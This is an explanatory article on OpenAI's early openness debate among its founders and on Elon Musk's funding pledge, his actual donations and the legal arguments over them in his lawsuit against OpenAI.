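Critics pointed out that openness might make AI more dangerous. On 17 December, six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on the blog Slate Star Codex. He described open research as a trade-off. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, sharing it stops any one owner from gaining too much power. But sharing AI that improves very quickly or is hard to control lets the most careless builder, who can use the latest design without waiting to make it safe, set the pace.

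On 2 January 2016, someone sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay. The sender's name was blacked out in the copy released in 2024, but a version from the trial identifies him as Hassabis, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might "increase the risk to the world", and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had an interest in discouraging OpenAI's approach because he ran its main competitor, but Alexander had made the same case without that interest.

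Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders six minutes later. Sutskever did not try to rebut it, and summarised the danger as a "hard takeoff", in which AI advances suddenly and very fast. If safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, then open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He proposed becoming less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly medium term.

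Five minutes after that, Musk replied "Yup".

Sutskever's answer works only if someone notices that AI is getting close in time to stop publishing, which would be hardest in a sudden takeoff. By then, careless builders might already have most of what they needed. The answer also gave "open" a meaning that few outsiders would have guessed, three weeks after OpenAI had used the word to attract them at its launch.

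"Yup" is weak evidence by itself, since Musk could have been agreeing with the summary of Alexander's essay and paying little attention to the rest. His exchange with Brockman that March is much better evidence. Brockman asked him to approve a carefully worded statement for Wired, which said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology", and that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. Musk replied "Sounds good" about six hours later. He had also agreed in June 2015 to Altman's "ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Together, these replies make it very unlikely that Musk thought OpenAI had promised to publish everything.

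### Musk's charge that OpenAI betrayed its openness

In February 2020, Musk posted that OpenAI "should be more open". That September, after Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, he posted that this seemed like "the opposite of open". The next month, he told Altman in a text to "at least change the name". Fortune (2023) reported that he later called OpenAI a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". In his first lawsuit, he called it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024).

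OpenAI (2024) responded by publishing the "Yup" email and arguing, correctly, that Musk had always understood that the mission did not require it to open-source AGI. But in his first complaint, filed days before OpenAI released the email, Musk had already described an agreement that OpenAI would be open source subject only to safety concerns and would not keep its technology secret for commercial reasons. Sutskever and Brockman had both justified future secrecy by the danger of sharing, and neither had mentioned protecting revenue or an investor's exclusive licence. No jury decided whether the founders had made such an agreement, because the judge dismissed Musk's claim for breach of an express contract and he dropped his implied-contract claim in October 2025.

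Some evidence suggests that commercial motives influenced OpenAI's later decisions. In October 2022 Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability, a company known for open models, or anyone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email quoted in Willison, 2026). Using openness to hold back competitors is different from using it to keep any one company from dominating AI.

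Musk was not much more committed to openness. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, by then at Tesla, wrote to him that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, open research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance "for free". Musk forwarded the note to Brockman and Sutskever and told them Karpathy was right. Karpathy's main proposal was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, so Musk may have been endorsing that more than the remark about openness. Even so, he did not object to secrecy for competitive reasons when he thought OpenAI was losing.

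According to KTVU, Brockman testified that OpenAI had open-sourced none of its technology while Musk was there. That is not literally true, since OpenAI released Gym, an open-source toolkit for training AI agents, in April 2016, but Brockman may have meant its most advanced models. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Musk's sincerity by arguing that if he really believed AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set up xAI as one. That is a fair criticism of Musk in 2023 but weak evidence of what he believed in 2015.

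## The $1 billion pledge and what Musk gave

Altman and Brockman originally planned to raise $100 million, a tenth of what OpenAI announced. When Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 22 November 2015, Musk replied within two hours that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He thought they should say they were starting with a $1 billion funding commitment. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

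Musk therefore chose the figure at least partly for how it would sound, but he also guaranteed it, offering to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors didn't give. He set no deadline. He fairly described this written offer at the trial when he conceded, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars, yes," according to The Verge's *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026).

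The founders did not mention Musk's guarantee when they announced OpenAI in December. They credited the $1 billion to all nine donors and expected to spend little of it at first. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) wrongly reports that OpenAI announced a commitment by Musk of up to $1 billion, which he had made only privately. OpenAI said in its counterclaims that Musk had pledged the whole sum. That is closer to the truth than the announcement suggests, but it leaves out that other people's gifts would have reduced what he owed.

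Altman's requests to Musk were much smaller. In October 2015, by Field's account, he suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked whether Musk could give another $30 million over the next five years. He hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week", but Gates was not among the donors in December. He doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would contribute, because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Field paraphrases the sums, and Altman may have meant $100 million as the total from everyone, including $30 million from Musk, since the founders were working with a $100 million total a month later.

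On 25 February 2016, Altman emailed Musk about OpenAI's financial needs, asking, "Can you do $20MM a year for the each of the next 3 years?" (Tech Emails). That would have been $60 million, or 6% of the $1 billion announced. Musk seems to have agreed, since his gifts of $5 million a quarter matched the rate Altman had asked for. OpenAI's lawyers later called those gifts "promised".

### What he paid

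Musk told the jury, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," after OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had asked him several times whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had used the same undisputed figure in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (available on FindLaw). She wrote that Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020.

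Taking the rent away from $38 million leaves $25.3 million, enough for five quarterly gifts. The last of them came in May 2017, so Musk probably made three in 2016 and two in 2017. The ruling also puts the rent he paid after leaving the board in February 2018 at just under $10 million. If he paid the earlier rent in equal monthly amounts, his giving looked roughly like this:

| Period | Gifts of $5 million | Office rent | Total |
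|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | $1 million | $16 million |
| 2017 | 2 | $2 million | $12 million |
| 2018 to September 2020 | None | $10 million | $10 million |
| Whole period | 5 | $12.7 million | $38 million |

On the stand, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, went through a summary of about 60 donations and said he had helped carry out all of them at Musk's direction. OpenAI spent much of the money on computing power, according to Courthouse News.

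Musk also provided four Teslas. The two sides' list of agreed facts, which his own lawyers had accepted, treated the cars as a gift to OpenAI, but Musk told the judge that he had bought them at full price and given them to individuals as a reward. Lawyers then asked Birchall about a document from OpenAI confirming the value of the donation, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto, 2026). The conflict is smaller than it seems, because Musk named the four employees who should get the cars and OpenAI passed them on as bonuses. The cars make little difference to the total.

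Musk's $38 million was 3.8% of the $1 billion pledge, but about 29% of OpenAI's total donations between 2016 and 2020, which came to only about $133.2 million. It was also about 63% of the $60 million that Altman had requested in February 2016, or 42% without the rent.

The 29% figure probably understates how much OpenAI depended on him at the beginning, because he had made all of his $5 million gifts by May 2017, while the total for all donors runs to 2020. He was still its biggest backer in 2017, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and he believed he should get a matching share of the planned for-profit company in return.

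Musk's giving falls furthest short when measured against his guarantee. Other donors gave about $95 million by the end of 2020, so if the full $1 billion had been due by then, Musk would have owed about $905 million. He gave far less than that, as OpenAI says, but he had set no date for paying, and OpenAI has not tried to collect. In its counterclaims, OpenAI instead accused him of interfering with its business through a "sham bid" of $97.4 billion in 2025, according to Courthouse News.

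Even the full $1 billion would not have met OpenAI's needs for long. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever wrote that they could probably build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware". Musk told the others in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". The unpaid pledge left OpenAI with less money, but OpenAI would probably have looked for investors even if Musk had paid it.

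### $44 million, $50 million and $100 million

Musk has given several larger figures. The highest came in March 2023, when he posted that he was confused about how "a non-profit to which I donated ~ $100M" had become a for-profit worth $30 billion. That figure is more than two and a half times what he later swore to. In May 2023, he told CNBC that the amount was around $50 million. TechCrunch checked tax records that month and could trace only about $15 million to him with certainty. This was too low because most of his money had reached OpenAI through other charities.

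The $44 million figure comes from Musk's first lawsuit, according to The Decoder. OpenAI said in its public reply in March 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

The extra $6 million seems to come from 2017. According to The Hans India, Musk said in his amended complaint that he gave over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. The 2016 figure matches the table above, but the 2017 figure is about $8 million too high. His lawyers may have counted a $5 million gift that Birchall had ready in August 2017 but never sent, though this is a guess.

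In October 2022, Musk texted Altman that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding". These terms refer to stages at which investors buy shares in a startup, but Musk had made donations and received no shares for them. Altman replied that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up its for-profit arm and that Musk hadn't wanted it. In March 2019, Musk had asked Altman to be "explicit that I have no financial interest" in that arm.

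### Why the payments fell

In the summer of 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm that could raise more money than donors would give. Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control, and Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would end up controlling AGI alone. The talks collapsed in September. The others also declined to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk then left the board in February 2018.

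Musk stopped the quarterly gifts while those talks were still going on. In August 2017 Birchall told him he had "held off" on the usual $5 million and asked whether to keep doing so. Musk said yes. In another email, which Lopatto quoted from the trial, Birchall wrote that the payment had been ready when he heard that funding was on pause until Brockman and Sutskever "came to terms on the right path moving forward".

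At the trial Musk said he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders. That may well be true, but he was also negotiating for control of the new company when he stopped the money, and Birchall's email suggests that he was using the gifts as leverage. He did not explicitly tie them to the nonprofit form until 20 September, when he wrote that he would no longer fund OpenAI without "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for the others to create a startup.

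Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar message through Shivon Zilis, a colleague of Musk's. Musk testified that after these reassurances he "continued to donate over $10 million", according to The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*. The amount is about right, but nearly all of it was rent, and he never resumed the quarterly gifts.

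Brockman's private notes make the reassurances look worse. In November 2017 he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk had good reason to distrust what he was told that autumn. But he had already stopped the large gifts by then, so neither the notes nor the conversations they describe can have been the reason.

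### Through YC and donor-advised funds

Musk paid most of this money to OpenAI indirectly. At first OpenAI had no tax-exempt status of its own, so it told him to give through YC.org, Y Combinator's charity. YC.org acted as OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts for a project that can't yet take tax-deductible donations itself. It assured Musk beforehand that it could pass the money on.

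Once OpenAI had its tax exemption, Musk gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately, but the fund then owns the money and the donor can only advise where it should go. The fund usually follows the advice, though it has no legal duty to do so. Neither side could identify a time when YC.org or the funds had failed to pass on Musk's money as he asked.

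In October 2025 OpenAI argued that Musk's lawsuit should fail because he had given by this route. Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", its lawyers wrote, because YC.org and the two funds had made them. They said he had given up control of the money in exchange for a tax deduction and so had no standing, or legal right to bring the claim. They relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 case in which the Ninth Circuit ruled that a donor could not sue his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. They added that no court had ever let someone who gave through such a fund sue the charity that finally received the money.

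OpenAI had a serious legal argument, but its account of who gave the money was strained. OpenAI itself had sent Musk to YC.org, and in the same lawsuit it criticised him for giving too little.

Musk replied that he had made the gifts for a specific charitable purpose, on the basic terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers said that he had attached no conditions of his own. They pointed out that OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and that Musk had access to these and never objected.

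Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument about standing in January 2026. She wrote that *Pinkert* was about the fund's own fees, whereas Musk had used his right to advise the funds to send money to a charity and was suing that charity. She thought that ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce. She also relied on a California case in which the court let a donor sue when UCLA failed to properly fill a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the donor had paid for. OpenAI's lawyers reasonably pointed out that the UCLA donor had a contract that redirected the gift if the university broke its terms, while Musk had kept no such right.

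Donors rarely get this far in court. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that "as a general rule" someone who gives to a charity cannot sue when it changes course. The ruling was a real but limited win for Musk. Gonzalez Rogers decided that he could sue and that a jury should consider whether he had attached the two terms, but she did not decide whether he had, and the jury never reached the question.

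His own testimony on this point was weak. He acknowledged that he had no contract with OpenAI setting the terms of his gifts and had relied on its founding mission and corporate charter, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" He also said that no lawyer had drawn up conditions for the donations. An ordinary donor might reasonably think this way, but Musk had a family office and plenty of lawyers, and he had worried since October 2015 about what his money might lead to. He could have asked for written conditions but apparently did not.

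### Contributions other than money

When Savitt pressed him about the $1 billion, Musk answered that he had also contributed his reputation and his ideas. OpenAI's lawyers had already argued in their October 2025 motion that time, expertise and reputation could not be the property of a charitable trust, "even if valuable". This argument concerns trust law and does not settle how much his help was worth.

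In February 2023, Altman texted Musk, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," according to Fortune (2026). Altman had reason to flatter Musk, because he was trying to calm him down after a series of public attacks. But he sent the text privately, before anyone had sued, and Musk told the jury something similar.

Besides helping with recruiting, Musk's reputation made the young nonprofit a better advertisement for Microsoft's cloud services. In August 2016, when Microsoft was starting to supply OpenAI with discounted computing, a Microsoft slide deck about the laboratory listed him as a founder and co-chair. Microsoft might have offered a discount even without his involvement.

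The clearest example is Nvidia. Musk told the jury that he had been asking Jensen Huang "for access to the first AI supercomputers they were making", according to Robertson (2026). In his email he asked to buy the machine and stressed that OpenAI had nothing to do with Tesla. He was asking for early access rather than a free computer, but that access was valuable to a laboratory trying to catch up with Google, and probably few other people could have got it with one email. The trial exhibits include a photograph of Huang apparently delivering the machine, with Musk standing nearby.

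In June 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk hired away Karpathy, one of its founding members, to run Tesla's computer-vision work. In an email on Field's list of exhibits, he predicted that OpenAI's people would "want to kill me" but wrote that he had to do it. He testified that Karpathy had already decided to leave. In October 2017 he told a Neuralink co-founder that he had no problem with Neuralink recruiting from OpenAI, and around the time he left the board he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four more people to Tesla. He said at the trial that he didn't think he had seriously recruited anyone but Karpathy.
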